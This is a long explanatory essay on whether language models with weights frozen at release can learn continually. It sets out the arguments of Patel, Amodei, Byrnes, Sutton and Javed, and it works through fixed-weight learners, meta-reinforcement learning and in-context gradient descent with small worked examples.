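# Frozen weights at deployment: is continual learning a different kind of barrier for AI?

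## How language models are trained, frozen and put to use

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of adjustable numbers that researchers collectively call θ. Developers spend weeks or months setting the weights, then release the model and stop changing them, so a user six months after release gets the same θ as a user on the first day. People who start a new job get better at it by doing it, and they stay better. The equivalent ability in a model, improving with experience after release and keeping the gains, is called continual learning. Since mid-2025, people have disagreed about how hard continual learning will be to build, and whether it is the same kind of obstacle as those that larger models and more training have already overcome.

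### From random weights to a release

Few developers publish their whole training process, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute made a family of models, the larger of which has 32 billion weights. Before training began, the team chose the architecture, a transformer with 64 layers, and the tokenizer, a program that cuts text into words or pieces of words called tokens. Neither changed afterwards. The weights of such a network start out random (*Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer), and at that point the network produces gibberish.

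Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability π(x_t | x_<t; θ) to the token x_t that actually follows the earlier ones. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over many tokens, so it is large when the model gave the true continuation a low probability. An optimiser adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the loss, then moves on to the next batch. Ettinger and colleagues trained the 32-billion-weight model on 5.5 trillion tokens in batches of about 8.4 million, so they updated θ about 656,000 times. Most of the text came from crawls of the web between mid-2013 and late 2024. Two shorter stages followed, each on a collection of 100 billion tokens. One emphasised mathematics, code and question-answering. The other used long documents and increased the amount of text the model can handle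 at once from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens.

A model at this stage is good at continuing text but much worse at following instructions. The team next trained it on worked examples of good answers, with the reasoning written out, and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning came last. In this stage, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and a checker scores each one. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. If two of eight answers to a maths problem are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25. Each right answer then has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, and the update makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero, and the team discards the group because it would not change the model. This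 stage used about 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction-following and general chat.

That is learning by trial and feedback, and it changes θ. It also happens before release, on prompts that the developers chose.

Training the reasoning model from start to finish took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors. The team then released the model and stopped updating its weights, θ. It continued the reinforcement learning on its own copy for another 21 days and released the result as a separate model, Olmo 3.1 Think, which left the weights of the earlier release unchanged. One reason developers freeze weights is that users could otherwise teach a public model lasting bad behaviour. After release, the input text still varies, as do the intermediate values, or activations, that the network computes from it. Chance also affects the output, because the model normally picks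 each token at random according to its probabilities, so two users can get different answers from identical weights.

### Monday's correction, Tuesday's session

Suppose that on Monday an editor asks an assistant to tidy some interview transcripts. The assistant cuts the speaker's "um"s and also his "probably"s. The editor restores the "probably"s and explains that a hedge is part of the speaker's claim. The assistant keeps the hedges in the next draft, and by the fifth draft it can tell a real hedge from a verbal tic.

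The model's weights, θ, are the same for the first draft and the fifth. The first draft came from π(y | x; θ), where x is the request and y is the draft. The fifth came from π(y | c, x; θ), which adds only c, the conversation up to that point, including the rejected drafts and corrections. Researchers call this in-context learning, which means doing a task better because of what is in the context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time. According to Transformer, OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated this in 2020, and the longest context windows now available hold one to two million tokens.

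The correction affects later text through the network's attention mechanism. At each layer the network computes three lists of numbers for every token, called its query, key and value. It compares a token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and takes in a mixture of their values, weighted towards the best matches. The keys and values of Monday's correction stay the same as the conversation grows, so the serving software stores them in a KV cache rather than computing them again. The larger Olmo model keeps eight sets of keys and values per layer, and three in four layers use only the last 4,096 tokens. If each key and value is 128 numbers long, the usual width for a network of this shape, a full window of 65,536 tokens needs about 2.6 billion stored numbers, or 5 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The weights take 64 gigabytes at the same precision, but all users share one set of them, while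 every conversation needs its own cache.

On Tuesday the editor opens a new session. The context is empty again, the model samples the draft from π(y | x; θ), and the draft no longer contains the word "probably".

The software around the model can partly make up for this. On Monday it can save a note m, "keep the speaker's hedges", and put it at the start of Tuesday's context, so that the draft comes from π(y | m, x; θ). This is external memory, meaning files, databases or notes that a model writes and later reads back. Transformer explains that when Claude, Anthropic's model, seems to remember a user, it is consulting a separate database of chat information, much as it would consult an attached file. But m may not preserve everything in c. One line about hedges does not contain the five drafts from which the assistant picked up the difference between a hedge and a tic.

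| Where the correction could sit | End of Monday's session | Start of Tuesday's session |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (θ) | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Context window | The drafts and corrections | Empty, apart from any standing instructions |
| KV cache | Keys and values for Monday's text | Starts afresh |
| External memory | A note, if the software saved one | The same note, ready to go back into the context |

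### An ability and a mechanism

Someone could also have trained the model overnight on Monday's drafts. Tuesday's draft would then come from π(y | x; θ′), with new weights θ′ and no mention of hedges in the context. This is weight updating, one mechanism by which a system might learn continually. The editor wants the ability itself, which means that the assistant keeps the hedges on Tuesday, has learned something else by Friday, and after six months does things that nobody would have thought to put in a note.

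The two are easy to confuse. Transformer defines learning as what happens when a model updates its weights, and so concludes that Claude, even with a database, cannot really learn from its mistakes. On that definition, a model with frozen weights cannot learn, however its behavior changes. An editor who finds the hedges intact on Tuesday would be puzzled to hear that the assistant had learned nothing. If we define continual learning by its results instead, whether contexts and notes can ever deliver enough of it becomes an empirical question. This definition still rules some cases out. Monday's session alone does not meet it, because the assistant improved and then lost the improvement.

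The weights can also change without continual learning. When developers train a network on new material, it may lose earlier abilities, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Gains from separate changes may fail to accumulate, too. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors had a 27-billion-weight model edit some of its own weights. The best edit raised accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, but each session started again from the original weights, so no gain built on another. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and the newspaper found no independent replication.

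### Patel's complaint and Amodei's answer

The dispute in its present form began with *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025), an essay dated 2 June 2025. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can.) Patel, a podcast host, had spent more than a hundred hours building tools out of language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these jobs. He could have accepted that score, but he complained that the models didn't improve with practice: "You're stuck with the abilities you get out of the box." His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked, and nobody had needed to build a special training environment for each part of their job.

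Patel compares prompting a language model to teaching the saxophone using only notes on earlier students' mistakes. A child normally learns by blowing, listening and adjusting. In his comparison, each student gets one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes, tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice and fails, and the notes get longer. No child would learn to play this way, however good the notes became.

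The picture is exactly right that a new session is a new student with the same weights, θ, as the last one. But I think it biases the comparison by making the student a beginner.

The released model is closer to an accomplished player who is new to this band, and written notes do help such a player. A physical skill is also about the hardest kind to teach in writing.

Patel grants that models improve within a session. When he writes an essay with one, the first few paragraphs it suggests are bad, but after he tells it so and rewrites them, its next suggestions are good. That understanding of his taste is lost when the session ends. He considers one fix, a long session that the software keeps compressing into a summary, as Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code does. He expects such summaries to be brittle outside software engineering, a field where so much of the work is already text. Even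 in software engineering, he reports, Claude Code would undo an optimisation that he and it had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it.

The problem may still be solvable. Patel saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into current models, but he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. His forecast doesn't specify how the AI would learn. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt also leaves the mechanism open in a comment on the essay at Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He suspects that people learn on the job mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which reinforcement learning could imitate. Current systems are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he regards both as differences of degree. He also finds it very plausible that the better route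 builds on in-context learning.

Eight weeks after the essay, Alex Kantrowitz put Patel's "out of the box" line to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on the Big Technology podcast. Fortune (2025) dates the interview to 30 July. In the transcript from The Singju Post (2025), Amodei first plays down the problem, saying that ten million Nobel-level biologists who could never absorb another textbook would still make a great many breakthroughs. He adds that models already learn within the context window without changing their weights, and that he sees no reason in principle against a window of 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. A window that long would, he says, fill many but not all of the gaps. He also says there are ways to update the weights, perhaps with an inner loop that learns within an episode and an outer loop that learns across episodes.

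Lastly, he said that reasoning had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier and "turned out just to be RL" (reinforcement learning), together with letting the model write things down on the way to an answer. He suggested that continual learning might be another such problem, one that could be solved by "scale, plus a slightly different way of thinking about things". In The Singju Post's transcript, he hedged this with "maybe" and "some evidence", and he did not say what the evidence was. He also runs a company that sells the product under discussion. Still, his claim was more modest than a promise that bigger models will fix everything, because he said reasoning had needed a change of method as well as scale and predicted that continual learning would too.

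Patel and Amodei discussed this again in early 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel asked when a model would match a video editor six months into the job. Amodei called in-context learning a somewhat weaker and shorter-term version of learning on the job, and said it might be enough when combined with what models already learn in training. He gave the example of programming, where a new engineer may need six months to understand a codebase that a model reads into its context. Patel replied that a codebase is an unusually complete written record, and that few other jobs have one. He added that users see models get worse as contexts grow very long. Amodei attributed this to engineering problems, including how to store the KV cache, and said there was a good chance that a single model would be learning on the job within a year or two.

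The optimistic case relies on the precedent of reasoning, which developers dealt with before release. They changed the weights θ by reinforcement learning and froze them as usual, and the frozen model then wrote out its reasoning in the context window. But the editor's views on hedges do not exist yet when training ends, so the assistant has to learn them afterwards and retain them. It is therefore unclear whether the comparison with reasoning is fair.

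## The argument that continual learning is a different kind of barrier

Language models have gained several abilities that critics said they would never have, so it is natural to expect the next missing ability to arrive the same way. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects this of continual learning. Transformer quotes his view that if developers just keep scaling, they will get "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". The opposing argument has five steps and holds that this track record is irrelevant because continual learning is a different kind of obstacle.

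1. Earlier barriers were claims about which function a trained network computes. Someone said that no network of this sort would ever turn this kind of input into that kind of output.
2. Pretraining selects the function. With more compute, data and parameters, it finds weights θ for which the function f_θ is a better one.
3. After release, θ does not change.
4. So more pretraining cannot make θ change after release.
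5. So the past successes of scale are no evidence that scale will produce continual learning.

The first step is a historical claim, and a disputable one. The trouble in the logic comes later, between steps 4 and 5.

### The gap before the fifth step

Step 4 does follow. Let A(S) stand for the weights that training at scale S produces. In the train-then-deploy regime, the developer freezes these weights at release, so the weights on day t after release are θ_t = A(S). This doesn't depend on t, so the weights on day 200 equal the weights on day 1 at any scale.

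But this is nearly true by definition. "Frozen" describes something the developer does, and it would apply to any network, however capable. The Allen Institute kept training its own copy of Olmo 3 after the release, and nothing about the network prevented it.

Step 5 is a claim about the world, and a near-definition alone can't support it. The missing premise is that a system cannot improve with experience and keep the gains unless its weights change.

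Suppose that this mechanism premise is false. A deployed system also has a state s, which covers everything that it carries forward apart from the weights: the context, the stored activations, any notes. At each step it takes in an input x and produces an output y and a new state:

(y_t, s_{t+1}) = f_θ(x_t, s_t)

Here θ doesn't change over time, but the output on day 200 can differ from the output on day 1 because the state differs. Whether the later output is better depends on the function f_θ, which pretraining selects (step 2). So without the mechanism premise, the continual learning objection is another claim about what a trained network computes, like the others on the list.

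A fixed rule can improve with experience. A running average, for example, stores a count n and a mean m. For each new number x, it replaces m with m + (x − m)/(n + 1) and then adds 1 to n. If the numbers are independent readings of the same quantity, the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred readings give a tenth of the error of one. A job like editing transcripts takes far more than a running average can do. But if the mechanism premise is true, it must be because of the amount or type of learning we want from AI systems, and anyone defending the premise has to specify which amount or type that is.

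The gap is easy to miss because people use "continual learning" for both the ability and the mechanism. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* uses it for the mechanism. That suits its purpose because an operator can delete a harmful document from a model's external memory, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* uses the term for the ability. Under the Oxford definition, the mechanism premise is trivially true, and step 5 means only that scale will not make developers unfreeze their models. Step 5 is interesting if the term means the ability, but then the premise might be false. The argument sounds most convincing to someone who uses the Oxford definition at step 4 and has switched to the other by step 5.

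Even if the premise is true, "no evidence" is too strong. The premise implies only that pretraining alone will not be enough. The size of a network might still affect how well it can be updated, for better or worse. Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more when developers train them on new material, which would be a disadvantage of scale but would still make scale relevant.

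### Who holds which steps

The five-step version is a reconstruction. Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed come closest to asserting its middle steps. Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, and Javed was his student. They have started a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously, so they have a financial interest in the answer. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview, Javed accepts pretraining ("We can do as much pre-training as we want") but complains that the model stops learning once he is using it. These are steps 3 and 4 of the argument.

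Sutton supplies the premise about mechanism. When the interviewer Sonya Huang suggested that assistants already remember things about her and learn in context, he answered, "Their weights never change." He finds it weird that anyone expects a PhD's expertise from something that has stopped learning. But neither man argues from the history of earlier barriers, so steps 1 and 5, the ones that answer Lambert and Amodei, are reconstructed.

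The bluntest published statement that continual learning is a different kind of barrier is Pagidyala's Substack essay *Continuous Learning In LLMs Is An Oxymoron*. It dismisses memory layers, databases and retrieval systems as attachments to a frozen engine, and describes transformers as made for "large-scale statistical compression followed by inference over frozen weights". This conflates the transformer architecture with the decision to freeze its weights, which the five steps keep separate. A transformer's weights stay fixed because its developer has stopped the optimiser, and the same architecture had changing weights during training. The transformer's inventors were working on translation, but the purpose a machine was designed for doesn't settle what it can do.

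*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also says that with today's memory tools "the model itself stays frozen" and everything persistent is stored outside the weights. But it allows that such tools, with more scaling and better training, might be enough for any practical purpose, much as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. So a person can fully accept steps 3 and 4 and still reject the mechanism premise.

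According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, some other sceptics about scale think the structure of language models is wrong, and others blame the way developers train them. The frozen-weights argument is about what happens after training, so it could still hold even if the architecture and training were perfect.

### Byrnes on knowledge and information

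Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, set out the fullest defence of the mechanism premise in 2026. He thinks people who work with language models see the problem too narrowly, as a model losing track of information, and so propose longer context windows and better notes. Byrnes worries instead that the model fails to build knowledge, by which he means new ways of thinking about a subject, each based on the ones before.

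His central examples are AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, and a human brain over the course of a career. AlphaZero began with random weights and no expert games to copy. It reached mastery by changing its weights, with later changes building on earlier ones. Byrnes says no set of notes would let a 15-year-old skip the twenty years it takes to become a 35-year-old expert, and no context window could turn GPT-2, a model from 2019, into GPT-5.

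Amodei describes the AI he expects as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Byrnes imagines sealing that country off for the equivalent of a hundred years, with a virtual world to live in and no news from outside. If the inhabitants learned as people do, they would develop new sciences and new schools of philosophy. To judge whether language models with frozen weights would do the same, he considers a smaller case, in which a model has a textbook on a wholly unfamiliar science in its context window but its weights don't change. He is confident that the model could not understand the science, criticise it and extend it. If the country were sealed for only one minute, he thinks future models might match the humans, since people don't learn much in a minute either.

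His example is linear algebra. Suppose developers removed the subject and everything that depends on it from a model's training text, then gave the trained model the textbooks to read. A reader can't understand eigenvectors without matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without matrices, so a sentence from the middle of the book connects one unknown idea to another. The model has a fixed number of layers (64 in the larger Olmo 3) to work all this out before it produces its next token, and it uses the same layers with the same weights for the token after that.

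A human student, by contrast, changes as she reads, and by the third week she can understand chapter five. Byrnes adds that if the student could send her notebook back to herself in the first week, it would not help much, because she could not yet understand it.

An obvious objection is that a model can write out its reasoning, so it isn't limited to a single pass through its layers. It could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation suited to how it reads, and use that explanation when it gets to eigenvectors. Byrnes replies that the explanation just adds to the textbook. The model still reads it with the same weights and the same number of layers, and if understanding the subject takes more consecutive steps than those layers allow, no text will get around that limit.

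His reply holds only if no explanation is good enough to make a new concept usable in a single pass. That is a guess, and it could be wrong, because reinforcement learning might train a model to write unusually good explanations for itself, or to notice that one has failed and look for another. Byrnes said at the time that nobody had run the linear-algebra experiment. He pointed instead to the billions of dollars a year that companies spend on pretraining data, and to the trouble that models have with large, eccentric private codebases. Both observations fit his view, but they could also be explained by developers having given models little practice at learning from long, unfamiliar material.

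### A transformer watches another network learn

A language model picks up grammar in pretraining by imitating text. In his second argument, Byrnes says he thinks it can't pick up the process of learning in the same way, even though people who learn things wrote much of that text. He explains why with a case in which we know exactly what the learner is doing.

The learner is a deep Q network, the kind of program that DeepMind taught to play Atari games in 2013. For each screen s and each possible move a, the network estimates Q(s, a; w), the total score to expect from there on, where w are its weights. After each move it sees the points r that it won and the next screen s′, and in the simplest version of the method it then adjusts its weights:

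w ← w + α [r + γ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′; w) − Q(s, a; w)] ∇_w Q(s, a; w)

The bracket measures how much better things turned out than the network had estimated. The discount γ, slightly below 1, makes later points count for less. The factor α sets the size of the adjustment, and the last factor gives the direction in which to move each weight. If the network expected 10 points in total, and the move won 1 with a discounted 12 still to come, the bracket is +3 and the estimate for that move goes up. Over a million updates, this turns a network that moves at random into a good player.

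Suppose developers train a transformer to predict the next move in the full record of the deep Q network's play, from its first random moves to its millionth update. They then freeze the transformer's weights and let it continue playing from where the record stops. It may well play the way the deep Q network was playing by then. Over the next ten million moves, the real deep Q network might keep improving until it used strategies unlike anything in the record. Byrnes says the frozen transformer would not, even if its context window held all ten million moves.

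To explain why, he compares the candidates that the transformer can choose among with those available to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. No real computer could carry out this method.

| | Solomonoff induction | A transformer trained to predict the next move |
|---|---|---|
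| Candidates | Every computable procedure | Every function that some trained transformer computes in a forward pass |
| Source of the record | A deep Q network that updates its weights as it plays | The same |
| Result with unlimited data | The deep Q network itself, updates included | Whichever frozen transformer comes closest to it |

The deep Q network is a computer program, so the ideal method would eventually find it and could keep running it indefinitely. The transformer's training can only find another transformer. With θ fixed, that transformer would need to represent the changing weights w in its activations and reproduce millions of updates to them, each depending on the last. Byrnes says it could not do this even if it had ten thousand forward passes in which to write out its reasoning. In practice, he argues, the only way to find out what a large learning algorithm does after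 millions of steps is to run those steps with code that changes the weights, which means running the algorithm rather than imitating it.

Byrnes accepts that a network with a memory of a billion numbers could in principle store another network's billion weights there and update them at every step. But he thinks that in practice no realistic training process would produce such a network, and that it would run many orders of magnitude too slowly.

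This is a problem for the five steps. The mechanism premise was meant to show that the claim about continual learning is not a claim about what trained networks compute. But Byrnes believes the premise because he thinks no transformer we could feasibly train will compute a function that learns on this scale, which is itself a claim about what trained networks compute. He may be right. If he is, the new kind of barrier depends on one of the old kind, and the record of past predictions about what networks would never do is relevant.

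Released models are also trained with reinforcement learning, so an argument about imitation does not obviously apply to them. When a reader raised this, Byrnes agreed that he had been a bit sloppy and made the wider claim that meta-learning (training a system to learn new tasks quickly) cannot produce continual learning either. He says this follows from the same point about having to run the steps.

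This conclusion follows less well than he suggests. An imitator has to reproduce one particular algorithm, including its weights and millions of small adjustments. Reinforcement learning would reward any procedure that got better results as experience came in. A person can learn to play an Atari game without reproducing a deep Q network's updates, and in far fewer attempts. To rule out meta-learning, one would have to show that a frozen network can't implement any of the procedures good enough for the job, and the Atari example covers only one of them.

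Byrnes proposes a fair test of whether a transformer has learned how to learn. Some researchers train a transformer on the records of a reinforcement learner and report that it has, but Byrnes suspects that it has only learned the game. If you watch a friend take twenty tries to beat the last monster in a video game, and then beat it in two, you have learned about that monster but haven't shown that you are better at learning. Under his test, researchers would end the records well before the reinforcement learner has finished improving, then check whether the transformer goes on to play better than anything in them. The test is a good one, but Byrnes had read only three papers in the field and found nothing that convinced him, which is a thin basis for dismissing the whole field.

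Byrnes also has a demanding definition of learning. One critic pointed out that models now do programming tasks that take an expert eight hours, and that a person doing them would have to learn an unfamiliar codebase. Byrnes doesn't count this as learning for the model. He argues that a person who had read two billion lines of code, which he estimates would take a century of reading day and night, could do those tasks by recombining what she already knew. He may be right about that too, but then a great deal of paid work might need no learning in his sense. His own examples of learning take decades or centuries and produce new sciences, and he concedes that context might be enough for learning over a minute. Patel's example of a video editor six months into the job is between those timescales, and it is unclear from Byrnes's argument whether context would be enough there.

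Byrnes says readers should not infer that language models are dumb, or that they can't possibly scale to superintelligence. He expects somebody to invent continual learning for AI sooner or later, as a proper learning algorithm that changes weights. A language model that kept retraining itself on its own output would count as continual learning by his standards. He believes this would fail, but he treats that as a separate question.

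### The big world hypothesis

Sutton and Javed base their argument on an idea they named the big world hypothesis in a 2024 paper. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton explains that the world is massively more complex than any agent in it, so every agent must rely on crude approximations. He says the best approximation for one part of the world is a poor one elsewhere, so an agent has to keep learning as it moves.

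For example, suppose a forecaster can store only one number. It spends a hundred days in a town where the right answer is always 0, then a hundred in a town where it is always 10, and keeps alternating between them. If it must give the same answer every day, 5 is as good as any, and it is wrong by 5 every day. If it can repeat the previous day's right answer, it is wrong by 10 on the day it moves and correct on the other 99, an average error of 0.1. Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, describe the general situation as a small agent in a big world, where the agent cannot store all the information the world contains.

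With room for two numbers and a way to tell the towns apart, the forecaster would never need to learn again. If continual learning only saved memory, scale would gradually make it unnecessary, and the hypothesis would be a poor argument for a difference in kind. A 2025 conference paper, *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, addresses this weakness. It notes that earlier work imposed limits on the agent by hand, which can be ad hoc and may limit the benefit of scaling the agent up. In the setting it describes, the agent is part of its environment, and this constrains the agent whatever its capacity.

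Sutton makes the same point informally by noting that the world contains other agents. Javed adds that two of the largest systems in the world could never model each other completely, even if both were made larger, because they would be equally complex.

DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II after training on 971,000 human games and then playing against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Its win rate eventually levelled off. Some leading players guessed that this was because the league has only about a thousand members worldwide, so the same people met AlphaStar repeatedly and worked out how to beat it. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is what one would expect when a player that doesn't learn meets opponents who do.

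People who say that "frozen skills" are not intelligence often cite AlphaStar, and their main complaint is that it learned too slowly. A professional who played sixteen hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have about 23 years of playing time, and AlphaStar's self-play took more than 2,500 times as long. At that rate, unfreezing its weights would have done little good, because its opponents would have changed their tactics long before it had adjusted to the old ones. If this is right, updating weights is not sufficient for the ability that people want, whether or not it is necessary.

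The big world hypothesis is disputed. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts it with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, which holds that different networks converge on the same picture of reality as they improve. If the platonic hypothesis is right, an agent trained in rich enough simulations could learn the rules that generate the world and then cope with the real one without further learning. Under the big world hypothesis, the agent would have to keep deciding what to remember and what to forget.

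Sutton thinks simulation is hopeless as a substitute, because any simulator is a small world. Huang objected that some self-driving car companies had trained largely in simulation and done well. Javed replied that their engineers had to keep comparing the simulator with real roads and correcting it, so on his account the engineers were doing the continual learning.

The dispute may matter less than it seems in the example of the editor and her hedges, because a model could know everything general about language, people and editing and still not know what this editor wants this week. Shibhansh Dohare, who works on continual and reinforcement learning, told Transformer that many academics have robots in mind as well as language models, and a robot can encounter far more than a system that only processes text.

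Even if the world is always too big for the agent, it follows only that something in the agent has to keep changing, not necessarily the weights. The forecaster that repeats yesterday's answer follows a fixed rule, and it would do equally well if its one number were kept on a slip of paper. The big world hypothesis is a strong reason to want continual learning as an ability, but it gives much weaker support to the mechanism premise, which the five steps need.

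Sutton and Javed do argue for the premise itself. Huang asked whether the weights might hold the skills that everyone shares while the context holds what is personal. Javed answered that context could be part of it, "but you still need to be able to update the weights". His example was people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk at all, and over two or three years they relearn it by watching their feet, rebuilding a skill that had been settled since infancy. The example shows how deep relearning can go, but it is limited evidence for the premise because we can't compare a brain with a frozen version of itself. It shows that brains relearn by changing themselves, but not whether a system built differently could do it some other way.

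Sutton's reason is closer to Byrnes's. He says a language model got its concepts by updating its weights, and he sees no sense in letting that happen only once. Javed grants that new context changes a model's state, and that the model has already learned to predict differently when that state is different.

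## The reply that a network with fixed weights can still learn

Javed's concession about context supports most of the opposing view, which is that changing the weights is only one way to improve with experience. On this view, the frozen-weights argument confuses one mechanism for learning with the ability to learn.

The earlier formula for a deployed system, in which a fixed network acts on a changing state, is a special case of a form that fits any learner. When an experience x arrives, a learner in state s gives a response y and moves to a new state s′:

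s′ = F(s, x)

y = G(s, x)

The state changes while the rules F and G stay fixed, and this is also true of a training run. When the Allen Institute trained Olmo 3, x was a batch of text, s was the weights (plus some running totals that the optimiser keeps), and F was the training program. Nobody rewrote that program between batches, so Olmo 3 learned through a fixed rule acting on a changing state.

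| Learner | Fixed rule F | State s |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 during training | The training program | The weights θ and the optimiser's running totals |
| The deep Q network that plays Atari games | Its update formula, including α and γ | The weights w |
| A released model in conversation | The network, including its weights θ | The context and the KV cache |
| A released model that keeps notes | The network and the software around it | The context, the cache and the notes |

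So θ is part of the state during training and part of the rule afterwards. Sutton complains that assistants' weights never change, which amounts to saying that their rule never changes. But none of the learners in the table has a rule that changes.

This shows that a fixed θ does not rule out learning by definition, but not that released models learn well. A thermostat also has a fixed rule and a changing state, and it does not learn. People designed the training program to turn experience into improvement, whereas the F of a released model is whatever pretraining and reinforcement learning produced, and it may use new experience well or hardly at all.

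### Designed learners and trained ones

The idea is older than the transformer. Cotter and Conwell (1990), in *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, proved that recurrent networks with fixed weights can approximate learning algorithms that adjust weights. A recurrent network feeds some of its activations back into itself, so they carry over from one step to the next. The theorem covers most of the networks and learning algorithms in use at the time. As an example, they converted a network that learned by backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each weight should change, into one with fixed weights.

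A learner with a single adjustable number w shows why this is possible. It predicts wx, sees the right answer y, and corrects itself:

w′ = w + α(y − wx)x

If w starts at 0 and α is 0.2, the example x = 1, y = 2 moves w to 0.4. An engineer could store w as a weight and have a program overwrite it. Or w could be a signal circulating in a recurrent network, with fixed connections that do the multiplying and adding. The recurrent network does the same arithmetic without changing any of its weights.

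In *Learning algorithms and fixed dynamics* (1991), the same pair treated learning algorithms as equivalent to dynamic systems whose equations have fixed coefficients, which are systems of the form s′ = F(s, x). They had a practical use in mind, since a network that never rewrites its weights suits a silicon chip or an optical device. In *Fixed-weight on-line learning* (1999), Younger, Conwell and Cotter gave a method for designing such networks, in which the weights encode a learning algorithm and the loops hold what the network has learned. They compared the loops to short-term memory.

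In all of this work, people chose a learning algorithm and worked out fixed weights to carry it out. In 2001 Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues used training to find the weights instead. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) describes the set-up. A recurrent network receives a number x and has to output the matching y, and at each step it also receives the right answer to the previous step. Every episode uses a different function from the same family. No fixed answer to a given x can be right in every episode, so the network does well only if it works out the current function from the answers it has received. After enough training, it could do this for new functions with its weights held constant.

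Wang and colleagues extended the method to reinforcement learning, where the only feedback is the reward for the network's own choices. Their simplest test used two slot machines, each of which pays 1 with its own fixed probability and otherwise 0. The network isn't given the probabilities. It gets a hundred pulls per episode, and must use some to find out which machine pays more often and the rest to play that machine. Before each pull it receives its last choice, the last reward and the number of the pull. The team trained the network on 20,000 episodes, with new probabilities each time, then fixed its weights by setting the learning rate to zero and tested it on 300 more.

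With its weights frozen, the network lost less to bad choices than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard algorithms for this problem, but more than the Gittins index, the best possible strategy here. These results average the five best of a hundred training configurations, so a typical configuration would have done worse. When the team removed reward information from the network's input, its performance fell to chance. The network was therefore learning from the rewards, and it could store what it learned only in its activations. The 48 units that Wang and colleagues used hold 96 numbers in total.

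*Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes training as an outer loop that shapes the weights. The trained weights then run an inner loop, in which learning takes place in the activations. This inner loop can continue after the weights are frozen. Amodei used the same image in 2025 when he was asked how a model might learn on the job.

But Wang and colleagues reset the network's activations at the start of every episode, so it lost what it had learned about one pair of machines before it was given the next. The editor's Monday corrections are lost by Tuesday in the same way.

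### One step of gradient descent, without touching the weights

Transformers weren't built to run an inner loop, but Amodei told Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that he was surprised to see a model do linear regression around the time of the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. He recalled that when the model was given a list of house prices and floor areas it had never seen, it continued the pattern, though the regression was "not great".

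von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, found a way in which a single attention layer could do this. Suppose the context holds two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the question is what goes with 3. Ordinary training would start with a slope of w = 0 and take one step of gradient descent on the squared error. From zero, the step moves w to the step size times the sum of each x multiplied by its y. With a step size of 0.2:

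w = 0.2 × (1×2 + 2×4) = 2

The answer for 3 is then 2 × 3 = 6.

The attention layer gets there without ever computing w. Its weights make each example's key equal to its x and each value equal to its y, and they make the query equal to the new input, 3. (The real construction carries the values with a minus sign and flips the sign at the end.)

1. It compares the query with each key by multiplying them, which gives 3×1 = 3 and 3×2 = 6.
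2. It multiplies each match by the corresponding value and adds the results: 3×2 + 6×4 = 30.
3. It multiplies by 0.2, a number stored in its fixed weights, and gets 6.

If the examples are changed to (1, −1) and (2, −2) and the weights stay the same, the matches are still 3 and 6, the sum is 3×(−1) + 6×(−2) = −15, and the answer is −3. The slope was 2 in the first case and −1 in the second, and neither number was in the weights.

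A construction shows only that suitable weights exist, so von Oswald and colleagues also trained layers of this kind from scratch. Each training task had ten examples with ten-number inputs and its own hidden linear rule. After a correction for scale, the trained weights matched the constructed ones. The trained layer also behaved like gradient descent on inputs outside the training range, and it got worse when gradient descent did. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, for a single layer of this kind trained on similar linear regression data, the construction is a global minimum of the training loss.

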